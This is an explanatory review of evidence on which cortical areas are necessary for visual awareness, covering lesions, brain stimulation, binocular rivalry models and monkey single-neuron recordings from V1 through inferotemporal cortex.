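# Which parts of the cortex are necessary for conscious awareness? Evidence from binocular rivalry, brain damage and stimulation

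## What would it mean for a cortical region to be necessary for awareness?

The cerebral cortex is the folded sheet of nerve cells, a few millimetres thick, that forms the outer surface of the brain. Some areas respond to sights, others to sounds or touch, and others help to plan and carry out movements. Awareness here means having a subjective experience of something, such as seeing a face. Different aspects of it depend on different parts of the cortex, so damage in one place can take away the experience of colour but leave most of the rest of sight intact. Since about 1990 neuroscientists have tried to work out which areas awareness depends on, mostly by studying vision, and they have not agreed. In *Neural correlates of perceptual consciousness from within*, a review of recordings made inside the human skull, Stockart, Robin and colleagues (2026) report no consensus even on whether the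 prefrontal cortex, the foremost part of the brain, is one of these areas.

The word "conscious" has two senses that experiments have to distinguish. A person is conscious when awake and unconscious under a general anaesthetic. Someone who is awake may also be conscious, or not, of a particular thing, such as the hum of a refrigerator. The philosopher David Chalmers (2000), in *What is a Neural Correlate of Consciousness?*, thought that the two might well have different neural bases, with the overall state perhaps involving the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain through which most sensory signals reach the cortex, and specific contents involving the cortex. The question here is what has to happen in the cortex for an awake person to be conscious of specific contents, such as a face or a colour.

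### Neural correlates of consciousness

Francis Crick and Christof Koch gave the search for the neural basis of consciousness its modern form in *Towards a neurobiological theory of consciousness* (1990). They declined to define consciousness because they thought a definition would be premature. They assumed instead that at any moment some active processes in the brain correlate with consciousness and others do not, so one can ask where the first kind are and what is special about them. They set aside the brainstem system that keeps the cortex aroused, writing that to treat it as the seat of consciousness would be a little like mistaking the electrical supply for the characteristic part of a television set. Arousal and blood supply are enabling conditions, which awareness needs but which are not part of the neural basis of any particular experience.

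In *A framework for consciousness*, Crick and Koch (2003) described the neural correlate of consciousness (NCC) as the smallest set of neuronal events that gives rise to a specific aspect of a conscious percept. Chalmers had already argued that an NCC should be minimally sufficient, meaning that its state is sufficient for an experience and no smaller part of it would be sufficient by itself. If it did not have to be minimal, the whole brain would qualify as the NCC of pain, since a certain total brain state guarantees pain. He did not also require an NCC to be necessary, because if either of two separate systems could produce pain, neither would be necessary, and pain would have no NCC.

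Sufficiency also has to be limited to certain conditions, since nobody expects a piece of visual cortex, cut out and kept active in a jar, to see anything. In the full definition, the state of the system is therefore sufficient for the experience "under conditions C". Chalmers took these to be the conditions of a normally functioning brain, allowing for unusual stimuli and mild brain stimulation but not for damage. Where the experience has a content, such as a horizontal line, the system must also represent that content.

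Fink (2016), in *A Deeper Look at the "Neural Correlate of Consciousness"*, objects that scientists in practice look for a unique correlate, and that the definition hardly allows a decisive experiment between rival hypotheses. If an experience can have several minimal sufficient systems, evidence for one candidate need not count against another. Tononi and Koch (2015), in *Consciousness: here, there and everywhere?*, predict more than the definition implies. They expect that inducing the NCC will produce the percept and that disabling it will eliminate the percept. The second prediction holds only if the brain has no other way of producing the same experience.

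### Necessary, sufficient, correlated

A room with a ceiling lamp illustrates the difference between a necessary condition, a sufficient condition and a correlate. Current through the bulb is sufficient to light the room if the bulb is intact, but it isn't necessary, because daylight would also light the room. As the house is wired, the wall switch must be closed for the lamp to shine, though closing it does nothing if the bulb is missing. A solar-powered calculator on the table turns on whenever the room is bright. An observer who could only watch would see the switch, the current and the calculator all change with the light, and could fairly call each of them a correlate. To tell them apart, the observer would have to intervene. Removing the calculator would leave the room bright. If a wire bypassed the switch, the lamp would still shine, which would show that the switch mattered only as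 a way of getting current to the bulb.

The neural events that accompany seeing a face are mixed in the same way. The brain has to process signals from the eyes before the person sees anything, and afterwards the person may remember the face, name it or press a button. De Graaf and Sack (2014), in *Using brain stimulation to disentangle neural correlates of conscious vision*, call the earlier events prerequisites and the later ones consequences. They reserve "substrate" for the activity that directly underlies the experience, which is roughly Chalmers's NCC. To test whether an event is a prerequisite, they imagine the substrate arising without it, as may happen when a person dreams of a face. If the event is only a prerequisite, the experience would be the same.

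The neural consequences of an experience are hard to classify. De Graaf and Sack describe them as neither necessary nor sufficient for the experience, whereas Pitts and colleagues (2014), in *Isolating neural correlates of conscious perception*, call them sufficient but not necessary. The disagreement is mostly about wording, because activity that occurs only after an experience is a reliable sign that the experience took place, even though it did not help produce it.

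A region is necessary for a given kind of experience if that experience cannot occur without it. This differs from being a neural correlate of consciousness (NCC). A region could be necessary merely because it supplies the substrate of the experience with its input, a possibility De Graaf and Sack consider for the primary visual cortex. Conversely, a region could be part of the substrate in a healthy brain and still be dispensable if another region can take over.

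A region can also be necessary for one kind of experience but not for others. Crick and Koch used the term "essential node" for a patch of cortex without which one aspect of a percept cannot become conscious. They pointed to patients who have lost colour vision, face recognition or motion perception but kept most of their experience. They added that a node cannot produce awareness alone, because if its output connections stopped working, its neurons could fire as usual but have little effect.

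### A map of the regions

Signals from the retina pass through the thalamus to the primary visual cortex, V1, at the back of the head. Neurons in V1 respond to simple features, such as an edge at a particular angle, within a tiny patch of the visual field. Signals then move forward into the later visual areas, together called the extrastriate cortex. Two of these areas, V4 and MT (also called V5), come up often in research on awareness. V4 neurons respond mainly to colour and shape, and MT neurons respond mainly to motion and depth. One route continues along the lower side of the brain to the inferotemporal cortex, or IT, in the temporal lobe, where neurons respond to objects and faces over much larger parts of the visual field. Another runs up to the parietal cortex, towards the top and back of the head, which is involved in attention and in locating things relative to the body.

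All of these areas lie behind the central sulcus, a groove that runs down each side of the brain from near the crown. The primary motor cortex, M1, lies immediately in front of the sulcus and sends movement commands to the spinal cord. The premotor cortex, in front of M1, helps prepare movements. The prefrontal cortex, or PFC, fills the remaining space behind the forehead and takes part in planning, working memory and decisions.

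Connections between visual areas run in both directions, not only in the order described above. Crick and Koch noted in 1990 that macaque monkeys have perhaps two dozen visual areas, and that nearly every forward connection between them has a return connection at least as strong. They also noted that nobody had found a single area whose neurons correspond to everything a person sees.

Theories of awareness place its basis in different parts of this map. Cleeremans, Mudrik and Seth (2025), in *Consciousness science*, cite a review that counted more than 200 approaches to explaining consciousness, but the argument about location turns largely on four:

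- Global neuronal workspace theory holds that a content becomes conscious when a sudden "ignition" broadcasts it through the brain, by way of neurons in the parietal and prefrontal cortex.
- Higher-order theories hold that a sensory representation becomes conscious only when the brain also represents or indexes that representation, generally in the prefrontal cortex.
- Recurrent processing theory identifies awareness with feedback activity among the sensory areas themselves.
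- Integrated information theory ties awareness to the part of the brain where information is most integrated, which its proponents expect to find in a "hot zone" of temporal, parietal and occipital cortex.

Activity in the back of the brain during seeing is consistent with all four. As Stockart and colleagues point out, anyone who thinks the sensory areas are enough has to show that nothing further forward is required, and recordings of the sensory areas can't show that.

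### What recordings can show

Experiments usually compare trials on which a person reports seeing a stimulus with trials on which the same stimulus goes unseen, or keep the stimulus constant while the percept changes, as in binocular rivalry, where each eye views a different image. Because the stimulus is the same, it can't explain a difference in brain activity, but the difference can still come from a prerequisite or a consequence of awareness. The person may have been more attentive on the trials when they saw the stimulus, and pressing a button to report it requires brain activity of its own.

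A fine electrode beside a single neuron records each impulse, so the experimenter can first establish what the cell responds to and then check whether it fires when the animal sees that thing. Chalmers thought that knowing what the cells respond to made single-neuron work in monkeys more informative than the brain imaging of the time. But the samples are small, typically two monkeys trained for a long time with rewards, and the monkeys can't give a verbal report of what they saw.

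Functional MRI measures the BOLD signal, a change in blood oxygen that reflects neural activity indirectly. It covers the whole human brain and localises activity well, but it pools the activity of very large numbers of neurons and is too slow to show the order of events within a fraction of a second.

Intracranial electrodes fall in between. Surgeons implant them on the surface of the cortex or deep within it, in people with severe epilepsy, to find where seizures start. An ordinary contact picks up the activity of 3 to 5 millimetres of cortex, with a signal-to-noise ratio ten to a hundred times higher than that of scalp electrodes, and microwires can pick up single neurons. But surgeons place the electrodes according to the patient's illness, and Stockart and colleagues note that occipital and parietal regions are often sparsely covered.

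Decoding can be applied to any of these signals. A computer program learns to use the pattern of activity to predict what was shown or seen. Success proves that the pattern carries the information. Crick and Koch observed that a single-layer network could reliably tell faces from other things if it received the activity of the right part of IT, but not if it received the activity of the retina. The retina carries the information too, but in a form that needs much more processing, and a powerful enough decoder could extract it. So decoding shows what information an analyst can extract from a region, but does not show whether the rest of the brain uses it. Failure to decode is even weaker evidence, because a scanner or a large electrode can miss a code carried by a few scattered neurons.

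### What intervention adds

In task-based imaging, researchers vary what people do and observe the brain. With lesions and stimulation, the brain is altered and researchers observe the effects on behavior and experience, so Siddiqi, Kording, Parvizi and colleagues (2022), in *Causal mapping of human brain function*, rank these methods above imaging as evidence about causes. If disrupting a region abolishes a percept, activity there was not just a consequence of the percept, but it could have been either a prerequisite for the percept or its substrate.

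The oldest evidence of this kind comes from strokes, injuries and operations. Such damage is often large and does not follow anatomical boundaries. Even deliberate lesions in animals may cut fibres that merely pass through the target region. *A robust role for motor cortex* (2023) describes this problem for surgical methods.

Transcranial magnetic stimulation (TMS) can be used on healthy volunteers. A brief current in a coil held against the head creates a rapidly changing magnetic field, which induces an electric field in the cortex underneath and makes neurons fire. A pulse over the back of a resting brain can make the person see a flash of light, called a phosphene. A pulse delivered while the same tissue is processing an image can disrupt the processing and make the image vanish. TMS reaches only regions near the surface. Direct electrical stimulation through implanted electrodes is more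 precise and can reach deep structures, and the patient is awake and can describe what changes.

Both kinds of stimulation affect more of the brain than the targeted site. *A data resource from concurrent intracranial stimulation and functional MRI* presents scans of 26 patients in which electrical stimulation at one site activated distant parts of the brain. Losing one region can also change how distant regions work, an effect called diaschisis. An experience that follows stimulation of a region, or disappears after its loss, may therefore depend on tissue elsewhere. A lack of effect can mislead too. Surgeons have long treated a site as uninvolved in a task if stimulating it causes no errors, but *Causal parametric language mapping with electrical stimulation during awake neurosurgery* (2026) shows that the effect depends on when the current starts and stops, and that stimulation can change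 how quickly patients give correct answers.

A permanent lesion can also hide a region's importance when another region compensates for the loss. For example, the frontal eye field, in the frontal lobe, and the superior colliculus, in the midbrain, can each trigger rapid eye movements. According to *Methods matter*, a primer on lesion techniques, an animal that permanently loses one of the two has only temporary difficulty making these movements, while an animal that loses both has lasting difficulty.

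Quintana, Bounds and colleagues (2025), in *Dissociating instructive from permissive roles of brain circuits*, trained mice to detect faint patterns and used light-sensitive proteins to silence the primary visual cortex (V1) with light. Silencing V1 on a third of the trials severely impaired detection. They then kept the light on throughout each daily session for six days, and on the first of those days the animals' detection threshold was already statistically indistinguishable from its level without silencing. When they returned to occasional silencing, the impairment came back within a day. Quintana and colleagues conclude that mice use V1 by default but that other circuits can replace it. The light reduced V1 firing by only about three-quarters, but mice whose V1 was removed also recovered much of their performance within about a week. Detecting a pattern is not the same as being aware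 of it, and the mice could not report what they experienced. Studies of awareness still face the same problem of method, because brief inactivation can make a replaceable region seem necessary, and testing after recovery from a permanent lesion can miss what the region normally does.

Chalmers argued that a neural correlate of consciousness (NCC) is an NCC only relative to a brain's architecture, which a lesion changes. Cutting a region's outputs might abolish awareness while the region itself keeps working, and this would not prove that the region was outside the NCC before the cut. Lesions can show that a region is unnecessary more clearly than they can show that it is necessary. If awareness disappears, the region may have been the substrate, a source of input to it, or connected to something else that failed. But if a kind of experience persists after the region has been completely destroyed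 in both hemispheres, that experience can occur without the region, even if the region contributed to it before the damage. Natural damage in humans seldom meets this condition, because a stroke or tumour rarely destroys the same area on both sides and nothing else.

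## What does binocular rivalry show that ordinary viewing does not?

In ordinary viewing, what a person sees changes when the image changes. A region that merely registers the image will then change its activity at the same moment as a region that awareness depends on, so researchers can't tell the two apart from recordings. In binocular rivalry, what a person sees changes while the images stay the same. The viewer looks into a stereoscope, an arrangement of mirrors that shows each eye a different picture, such as a face to the left eye and a house to the right. For a second or two the viewer sees only the face. Then patches of the house appear and spread until the face has gone, and a little later the face comes back. The alternation continues at irregular intervals for as long as the viewer keeps looking.

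Suppose a neuron responds to faces. If it fires strongly whenever the viewer sees the face and falls quiet whenever the viewer sees the house, the unchanging pictures can't explain the difference. If it keeps firing at the same rate while the viewer sees only the house, its firing is not enough for seeing a face. Blake and Logothetis (2002), in *Visual competition*, infer that activity must fluctuate at some stage of the visual pathways, but this doesn't establish which stage. Even a neuron whose firing follows what the viewer sees may not be part of the substrate of the experience. It may only help determine which picture the viewer sees, or respond to the outcome.

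The argument also depends on the input staying constant, but eyes move and refocus, which might cause the switches. Logothetis (1998), in *Single units and conscious vision*, reviews experiments that make this unlikely, because rivalry also occurs between afterimages, between images held still on the retina by an optical device, and in people whose focusing muscles have been paralysed with a drug. Viewers also can't keep one picture in view for as long as they like, though with practice they can change the rate of alternation somewhat.

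While rivalry hides a picture from awareness, the brain continues some of its analysis of that picture, but not all. After someone stares at tilted lines, vertical lines look tilted the other way, and this after-effect grows with the length of exposure. Logothetis describes studies in which it grew just as much when rivalry hid the lines for part of the time. But suppression weakened the after-effects of more complex patterns, such as spiral motion and illusory contours.

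### Levelt's laws

The French scientist Du Tour described rivalry between colours in 1760. Charles Wheatstone, who invented the stereoscope, gave the first systematic account in 1838. He showed a different letter to each eye and found that the letters did not merge. One was visible for a while, then broke into fragments that mingled with pieces of the other. The psychologist Willem Levelt later measured the timing of these changes. In *On Binocular Rivalry* (1965), he noted that when one eye is shown lines at right angles to those shown to the other, the viewer sees a constantly changing mosaic and never a lattice of crossed bars.

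Levelt proposed four laws that relate the alternation to the "strength" of each image, which depends on properties such as contrast, sharpness and number of contours. Brascamp, Klink and Levelt (2015) revised these laws in *The ‘laws’ of binocular rivalry*, based on fifty years of experiments.

| Law | Original form (1965) | Revised form (2015) |
|---|---|---|
| I | Strengthening one eye's image increases the share of time for which the viewer sees it. | Unchanged. |
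| II | Strengthening one image leaves its own periods of visibility as long as before and shortens those of the other image. | A bigger difference in strength mainly lengthens the periods of the stronger image. |
| III | Strengthening one image speeds up the alternation. | A bigger difference in strength slows the alternation. |
| IV | Strengthening both images speeds up the alternation. | Generally true of equal increases, but the effect may reverse when the images are barely visible. |

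Levelt's second law is that changing the strength of one eye's image mainly affects how long the other eye's image stays in view each time it appears. This is surprising because a stronger image might be expected to stay in view longer itself. In tests on ten people, Levelt blurred the left eye's image or lowered its contrast. The left image stayed in view for as long as before, while the right image lasted longer. But these tests covered a limited range, because Levelt kept one image at 89 per cent contrast and lowered the other, to as little as 8 per cent. In *The time course of binocular rivalry reveals a fundamental role of noise*, Brascamp, van Ee and colleagues (2006) tested four people with combinations that ranged from near the limit of visibility to full contrast. When they held one image at a low contrast and strengthened the other, the main change was in how long the strengthened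 image stayed in view, the opposite of Levelt's law.

The first law has become nearly circular, because researchers now count a property as "strength" if it makes an image visible for more of the time. It remains useful as long as the properties identified this way also obey the other laws, and most do. But when Skerswetat, Formankiewicz and Waugh (2018) set a pattern of light and dark stripes against one of high- and low-contrast stripes, none of the laws held (*Levelt's laws do not predict perception when luminance- and contrast-modulated stimuli compete*). The revised laws do, however, describe some illusions that don't involve a conflict between the eyes, such as a rotating sphere of dots that seems to reverse direction.

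### Two populations that inhibit each other and tire

Nearly all neural models of rivalry share two assumptions. The neurons for one image inhibit the neurons for the other, and neurons that have been firing for some time become harder to drive, which physiologists call adaptation. A model that Hugh Wilson published in 2007 is among the simplest, and Whyte, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *A minimal physiological model of perceptual suppression and breakthrough in visual rivalry*, extended it to newer experiments. If firing rates settle instantly and the neurons do not excite themselves, it reduces to

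E₁ = [S − βE₂ − gA₁]₊

τ · dA₁/dt = E₁ − A₁

with the same two equations for population 2, the subscripts exchanged. E₁ is the activity of population 1 and A₁ is how tired it is. S is the drive from the image, β the strength of the inhibition and g the strength of the tiring. The sign [ ]₊ means that a negative result counts as zero, since neurons can't fire at a negative rate. The time constant τ sets how slowly tiredness builds up and wears off.

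Take S = 1, β = 1.5 and g = 1, with both populations rested, so that A₁ = A₂ = 0. Suppose population 1 gets ahead. Then E₁ = 1, and population 2 receives 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, which keeps it silent. As population 1 tires, its activity is E₁ = 1 − A₁, and solving the second equation gives

E₁ = ½(1 + e^(−2t/τ))

so activity falls from 1 towards 0.5. Population 2 escapes once 1 − 1.5E₁ rises above zero, that is, when E₁ drops below 0.67. This happens at t = (τ/2) ln 3, or about 0.55τ, which is 1.1 seconds if τ is 2 seconds. The takeover is then abrupt, because every bit of activity in population 2 reduces the inhibition that was holding it down. Later phases settle at about 0.94τ, or 1.9 seconds. They are longer mainly because a population that has just lost is still tired from its own turn and has to recover before it can escape.

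The model alternates only if inhibition (β) and adaptation (g) are both strong enough. If β were below 1, the two populations would fire together, which corresponds to seeing a blend. If g were only 0.4, E₁ would level off at 0.71, above the 0.67 threshold, and population 1 would stay dominant permanently. The model also roughly explains why a weak rival keeps the stronger image visible for longer. With a drive of 0.9 for population 2, E₁ has to fall to 0.6 before population 2 can escape, so the first phase lengthens from 0.55τ to 0.80τ.

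The model predicts that suppression weakens the longer it lasts. Whyte and colleagues cite a 2010 experiment that showed the suppressed eye test flashes resembling the rivalling pictures. People detected the flashes more easily the longer suppression had lasted, and the model's simulations reproduced this result. Earlier experiments had seemed to contradict the prediction because faint flashes were equally hard to detect throughout suppression, but those flashes did not resemble the pictures and probably stimulated other neurons.

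Once the model settles, its equations give every phase the same length, but real phases vary widely, with many short ones and a tail of long ones. A gamma distribution describes this shape, and in nine of Levelt's ten observers the standard deviation was about half the mean. Adding a random term to the equations produces such variation, because a chance dip can end the phase early as E₁ approaches 0.67.

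Models of rivalry that add only a little randomness to a regular alternation may not add enough. In a 2006 experiment, Brascamp and colleagues asked people to release the response buttons whenever they saw a mixture of the two images. Mixtures could last for seconds, and under some conditions about half of them ended with the return of the previous image. Three leading models based on inhibition and adaptation predicted much shorter transitions and too few returns. Brascamp and colleagues concluded that random fluctuations often have as much influence as adaptation near a switch, when the two images are almost evenly matched and either can become dominant.

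A recent result suggests that the simple model is missing something else. In *Transiently increasing suppressed stimulus strength shortens rivalry durations*, Knickel and Engel (2026) raised the contrast of the invisible image for about a second and looked only at phases that outlasted the pulse. The strongest pulses cut the average phase from 3.8 to 2.5 seconds, and even switches that happened long after the pulse came sooner than they otherwise would have. In the simple model, a pulse too weak to make the suppressed population fire would have no lasting effect. Knickel and Engel think information from the suppressed eye accumulates until it triggers a switch. They tested only six people, but the effect of the strongest pulses was reliable in each.

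### Do the eyes compete, or the pictures?

The equations apply whether the two populations are neurons driven by the left and right eyes or neurons that represent the face and the house, whichever eye sees each picture. The difference matters for locating awareness in the cortex. Signals from the two eyes first combine in V1, so competition between the eyes could take place there, before much of the brain has analysed the pictures.

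There was good evidence that the eyes compete. When a picture has just vanished, an experimenter can make it visible again at once by showing it to the eye that currently dominates. Test flashes shown to the suppressed eye must also be roughly three times as strong as usual for the viewer to notice them, even though they look nothing like the hidden picture.

Logothetis, Leopold and Sheinberg (1996), in *What is rivalling during binocular rivalry?*, tested whether the eyes or the patterns compete. They showed left-tilted stripes to one eye and right-tilted stripes to the other, and swapped the patterns between the eyes every third of a second. The stripes also flickered 18 times a second, which made the swaps hard to notice. People saw one tilt for about 2.2 seconds on average, through six or so swaps, and then the other, with timing like that of ordinary rivalry. If one eye had been suppressed,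 they would have seen the stripes change tilt three times a second, as they would with only one eye open.

Logothetis took this as evidence that rivalry in general is between central representations of the pictures. The experiment does not establish that, since stripes that flicker and swap between the eyes might engage a process that steady pictures do not. In *A monocular contribution to stimulus rivalry* (2013), Brascamp and other colleagues also reported that processing specific to one eye contributes even to this kind of rivalry. Most plausibly, competition occurs at several levels, in proportions that depend on the display. Whyte and colleagues, who model rivalry as competition between the eyes, accept this. They claim that such competition is enough to explain the depth of suppression in the experiments they simulated, not that all rivalry works that way. A change in V1 activity during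 rivalry may therefore reflect competition between the eyes, and need not mean that V1 activity is part of the experience of the picture the person sees.

### Making an image disappear on demand

In rivalry, perception switches at unpredictable moments, but flash suppression lets the experimenter control the timing. The experimenter shows a picture to one eye alone for a second or two, then suddenly shows a different picture to the other eye. For the next couple of seconds the viewer sees only the new picture, although the old one is still there. Reversing the order produces the opposite percept from the same final pair of pictures. Logothetis used this method with monkeys as well as people. The two kinds of trial differ in what came just before, so a neuron may respond differently because it has adapted to the old picture or because a new one has just appeared.

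Continuous flash suppression (CFS) hides an image for much longer than ordinary rivalry does. In *Continuous flash suppression reduces negative afterimages*, Tsuchiya and Koch (2005) showed one eye about ten different patterns a second while the other eye viewed a steady image. The steady image stayed invisible at least ten times as long. In *Demo 1*, an online demonstration of CFS, most people see only a stream of coloured patches and miss a set of stripes that is there throughout. If they stop the film, they begin to see the stripes and the last pattern alternate.

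Longer suppression is not necessarily stronger. New patterns keep driving fresh neurons, so the flashing side may never adapt, as in the case of g = 0.4 above. To measure strength, experimenters now raise the contrast of the hidden image until it breaks through, lower it until it disappears, and compare the two contrasts. In CFS, the viewer keeps seeing the flashing patterns and not the target, so to compare a visible target with an invisible one, researchers have to wait for the target to break through or alter the display. Altering the display gives up the constant input that made rivalry attractive.

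### How a monkey reports what it sees

Most recordings from single neurons during rivalry come from monkeys, which have to be taught to report what they see. In *Activity changes in early visual cortex reflect monkeys' percepts during binocular rivalry*, Leopold and Logothetis (1996) first trained two monkeys on ordinary images. The monkeys learned to look steadily at a spot of light and to press one lever for left-tilted stripes and another for right-tilted stripes. At first they received a reward for each correct response. Once they were more than 95 per cent accurate, they received a reward only at the end of an observation period of up to 25 seconds, and any mistake ended the period early. The experimenters then mixed in stretches of rivalry lasting 4 to 12 seconds.

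During those stretches there is no correct answer to reward, so a monkey might press the levers at random. Leopold and Logothetis checked for this in three ways. In some trials they waited for a lever press during rivalry, then gradually replaced one eye's stripes so that both eyes saw the same pattern. The monkey had to do nothing if the pattern matched its last report and respond immediately if it did not. The monkeys were correct more than 95 per cent of the time. The researchers also compared how long each phase lasted in monkeys and in humans. The monkeys' phases were longer, averaging 2.3 seconds against 1.4, but their spread relative to the average was almost the same. Finally, they changed the contrast of one eye's image, and the monkeys' reports shifted as human reports do and as Levelt's second law predicts at high contrast.

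In later experiments with pictures of objects, Logothetis and colleagues also trained monkeys to release both levers when they saw a physical blend of two pictures. During mixed percepts, the animals could then withhold a response instead of having to choose one picture.

A monkey pressing at random would be very unlikely to pass all these tests. The tests don't prove that a monkey has an experience like a person's. We infer that because monkeys and people behave similarly and have similar visual systems.

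### Replays and mixtures

Reporting a percept with a lever or button adds brain activity of its own. In people, researchers usually control for this with a replay. The experimenter records when the viewer's percept changed during rivalry, then shows pictures that actually change at those times while the viewer presses the same buttons. Activity common to both conditions can be attributed to seeing pictures alternate and reporting them. Activity that occurs only in rivalry, or is stronger there, may be related to a change that arises inside the brain. Replays also reveal careless observers, because the experimenter knows the right answers.

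This works only if the replay looks like rivalry, and rivalry is hard to imitate. In *The complexity of human subjective experience during binocular rivalry*, Yilmaz, Pabel and colleagues (2025) showed six combinations of faces, houses, stripes and moving dots to 52 people and analysed the results from 41 of them. Participants held down a key for whichever picture they saw and released both keys during a transition. After each block, they described and drew the transitions they had seen. They reported between two and three kinds of transition for each pair of images, and the researchers sorted the descriptions into 20 categories. Sometimes one picture spread across the other like a wave, and sometimes the viewer saw half of each, a patchwork, or one picture through the other as if transparent. Sudden switches, which the standard account of rivalry suggests, were most common with moving dots.

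The participants described the transitions from memory and knew beforehand to watch for them. Independent raters agreed only moderately on the categories, so the number 20 is approximate. But each person gave much the same descriptions in a second session about a month later. Mixtures were also a substantial part of the experience, since a typical transition lasted 1.4 seconds, compared with 1.9 seconds for a typical period with one picture in view.

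The kind of mixture also varies with the display. In the 2006 study by Brascamp and colleagues, people saw mostly patchworks at high contrast and mostly transparent overlays at low contrast. Larger images produce more patchworks, apparently because the two images compete separately in each small region of the visual field. Leopold and Logothetis therefore kept their stripes small, usually about one degree across, which is roughly half a thumb's width at arm's length.

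Button presses don't record what the mixtures look like during a transition. A half-face beside a half-house and a transparent face over a house both appear in the data as a moment with no key pressed. The length of that moment depends on how pure a picture has to be before the viewer counts it as a face, so two people with the same experience could produce different records. The problem is worse for brain imaging, where a difference between rivalry and replay may reflect how the mixtures looked rather than what caused the switch. This makes it harder to tell whether parietal and frontal activity drives the switches. Yilmaz and colleagues recommend replays that copy the appearance of each viewer's transitions as well as their duration.

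## Do neurons follow the percept more closely at later stages of visual cortex?

Between 1989 and 1997, Nikos Logothetis and his colleagues compared the firing of single neurons in several visual areas with the reports of monkeys trained to indicate what they saw during rivalry. The share of neurons whose firing changed with the percept rose from about 20% in the earliest areas to about 90% in the temporal lobe. This looks like evidence that awareness depends on late visual cortex, but its strength depends on which neurons the researchers counted and what the animals were doing at the time.

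### Macaque recordings, area by area

Rivalry does not seem to affect the signals that reach the cortex. Logothetis describes recordings by Lehky and Maunsell from the part of the thalamus that relays signals from the eyes. When alert monkeys looked at conflicting moving stripes, the firing of neurons there did not rise and fall as it would have if it followed an alternating percept. That suggests the changes in firing that follow the percept arise in the cortex.

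Logothetis and Jeffrey Schall published the earliest of the cortical studies in 1989. They recorded from motion-sensitive neurons in MT while monkeys viewed a different movement with each eye and reported which direction they saw. According to *On the Physiology of Bistable Percepts* (Logothetis and Leopold, 1995), about 40 per cent of the neurons changed their firing with the report. About another 30 per cent fired less throughout rivalry, whatever the monkey reported. The rest fired just as strongly when their preferred direction was invisible as when the monkey saw it. But MT receives signals directly from V1, so the changes might have begun in V1.

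Leopold and Logothetis therefore recorded from V1, the adjacent area V2, and V4 while two monkeys reported the tilt of rivalling stripes. For each neuron, they showed one eye the tilt that made the neuron fire most and the other eye stripes at right angles to it. Each neuron responded to a patch of the visual field only half to two-thirds of a degree across, so a small eye movement could shift the stripes off the patch and change the firing even if the percept stayed the same. They therefore discarded periods of rivalry when the monkey's gaze strayed too far. Firing changed with the report in 6 of 33 neurons in V1 and V2, and in 26 of 68 in V4.

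David Sheinberg and Logothetis then recorded neurons in the inferotemporal cortex (IT) and the neighbouring superior temporal sulcus, a long groove in the temporal lobe, in a study published in 1997. Their monkeys pulled a left lever for a sunburst pattern and a right lever for other pictures, such as people, animals and man-made objects. During rivalry, a typical face neuron fired strongly when the monkey reported seeing the face and fell nearly silent when it reported seeing the sunburst. About 90 per cent of the neurons followed the percept like this.

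| Area | Neurons whose firing changed with the percept | Neurons that fired more when their preferred image was hidden |
|---|---|---|
| V1 and V2 | 6 of 33 (18%) | None |
| V4 | 26 of 68 (38%) | 6 |
| MT | 40 to 43% | Some |
| IT and superior temporal sulcus | About 90% | None |

The 18 per cent at the low end of the gradient comes from only six of 33 neurons. Leopold and Logothetis could not tell V1 from V2 without examining the brain tissue, but thought that about half of the 33 lay in V1. With so small a sample, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from just under 10 to about 35 per cent. Their statistical test would also class about one in twenty unaffected neurons as changing with the percept, so one or two of the six may be false positives. Still, errors of this size can't explain the gap between 18 and 90 per cent.

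The counts also combine neurons that behave differently. A neuron was counted if its firing differed between the two reports, even if it had no clear preference for either tilt when both eyes saw the same stripes. Only 3 of the 33 neurons in V1 and V2 (9 per cent) and 12 of the 68 in V4 (18 per cent) fired more when the monkey saw the tilt they preferred in ordinary viewing. By this measure, the rise towards IT is steeper than in the table.

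However, the experiments tested early neurons with stripes and IT neurons with pictures of objects, which may have contributed to the gradient. Attention may also have contributed. Logothetis and Leopold found five V4 neurons that distinguished between tilts much better when the monkey had to judge the tilt than when it only had to keep its eyes still. If attention affects later areas more, it would produce part of the gradient even if all the areas were equally tied to awareness.

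Bahmani, Murayama and colleagues (2014), in *Binocular Flash Suppression in the Primary Visual Cortex*, found a small but reliable effect of flash suppression on V1 firing in both awake and anaesthetised macaques. An anaesthetised monkey presumably sees nothing, so the effect under anaesthesia is more likely to come from competition between the two eyes' signals than from experience. Functional MRI in people has shown larger changes in V1 than these recordings would suggest.

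### Neurons that fire for a hidden image

Unexpectedly, six of the V4 neurons fired more when the monkey reported seeing the other stripes and the neurons' preferred tilt was invisible. Logothetis and Schall had found similar neurons in MT. Logothetis and Leopold suggest that these cells supply the inhibition that keeps an image out of sight. They connect this with Levelt's second law, that strengthening one image mainly shortens the periods when its rival is visible. That would make sense if one group of neurons made an image visible and a different group suppressed its rival. But the law fails at some contrasts, so it gives the idea only limited support, and these experiments did not test whether the six cells inhibit anything.

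In V1, V2, V4 and MT, most neurons kept responding to their preferred image while the monkey reported seeing the other one. This helps to explain why simple after-effects build up normally during suppression. It also means that an animal can fail to see an image even when many neurons in several visual areas are responding selectively to it. Leopold and Logothetis called this a puzzle and did not know whether the neurons that followed the percept had different connections from those that didn't.

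Sheinberg and Logothetis found no neurons in inferior temporal (IT) cortex that were active only while their preferred image was hidden. Logothetis took this to mean that the competition between the two images is over by the time signals reach IT, where activity "might indeed be the physiological correlate of conscious perception". Later recordings have made this interpretation hard to defend.

### A moving spot instead of a lever

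Reporting could itself have affected the firing of the IT neurons, so Hesse and Tsao (2020), in *A new no-report paradigm*, designed an experiment that didn't require a report. They showed a face to one eye of a monkey and an object to the other, with a small spot on each picture. Every 800 milliseconds, the two spots jumped to new positions, always different from each other. The monkey only had to keep looking at a spot, and it received juice for following either one. Suppression generally hides one eye's whole picture, including the spot, so the monkey would see and follow only the spot on the visible picture. Hesse and Tsao could therefore infer from its gaze whether it saw the face or the object.

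Hesse and Tsao first tried this on six people, who also pressed buttons to report what they saw. Their gaze matched their button presses on 93 per cent of trials on average, and on at least 86 per cent for each person. The two monkeys, which had never learned to report a percept, mastered the spot task within a day or two. Because the spots jumped at random, the direction of an eye movement was not tied to the face or the object, so eye movements could not explain a difference in how neurons responded to the two.

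Hesse and Tsao recorded from ML and AM, two patches of IT in which most neurons prefer faces. AM lies further forward and receives input from ML. Among neurons that distinguished the face from the object when the monkey viewed one picture at a time, 200 of 348 in ML (57 per cent) and 153 of 210 in AM (73 per cent) showed the same preference during rivalry, according to which picture the monkey perceived. Another 10 per cent in ML and 2 per cent in AM reversed their preference. When Hesse and Tsao swapped the pictures between the eyes, along with their colours, most neurons still followed the face or object, which rules out a preference for one eye or for the colour of the spot.

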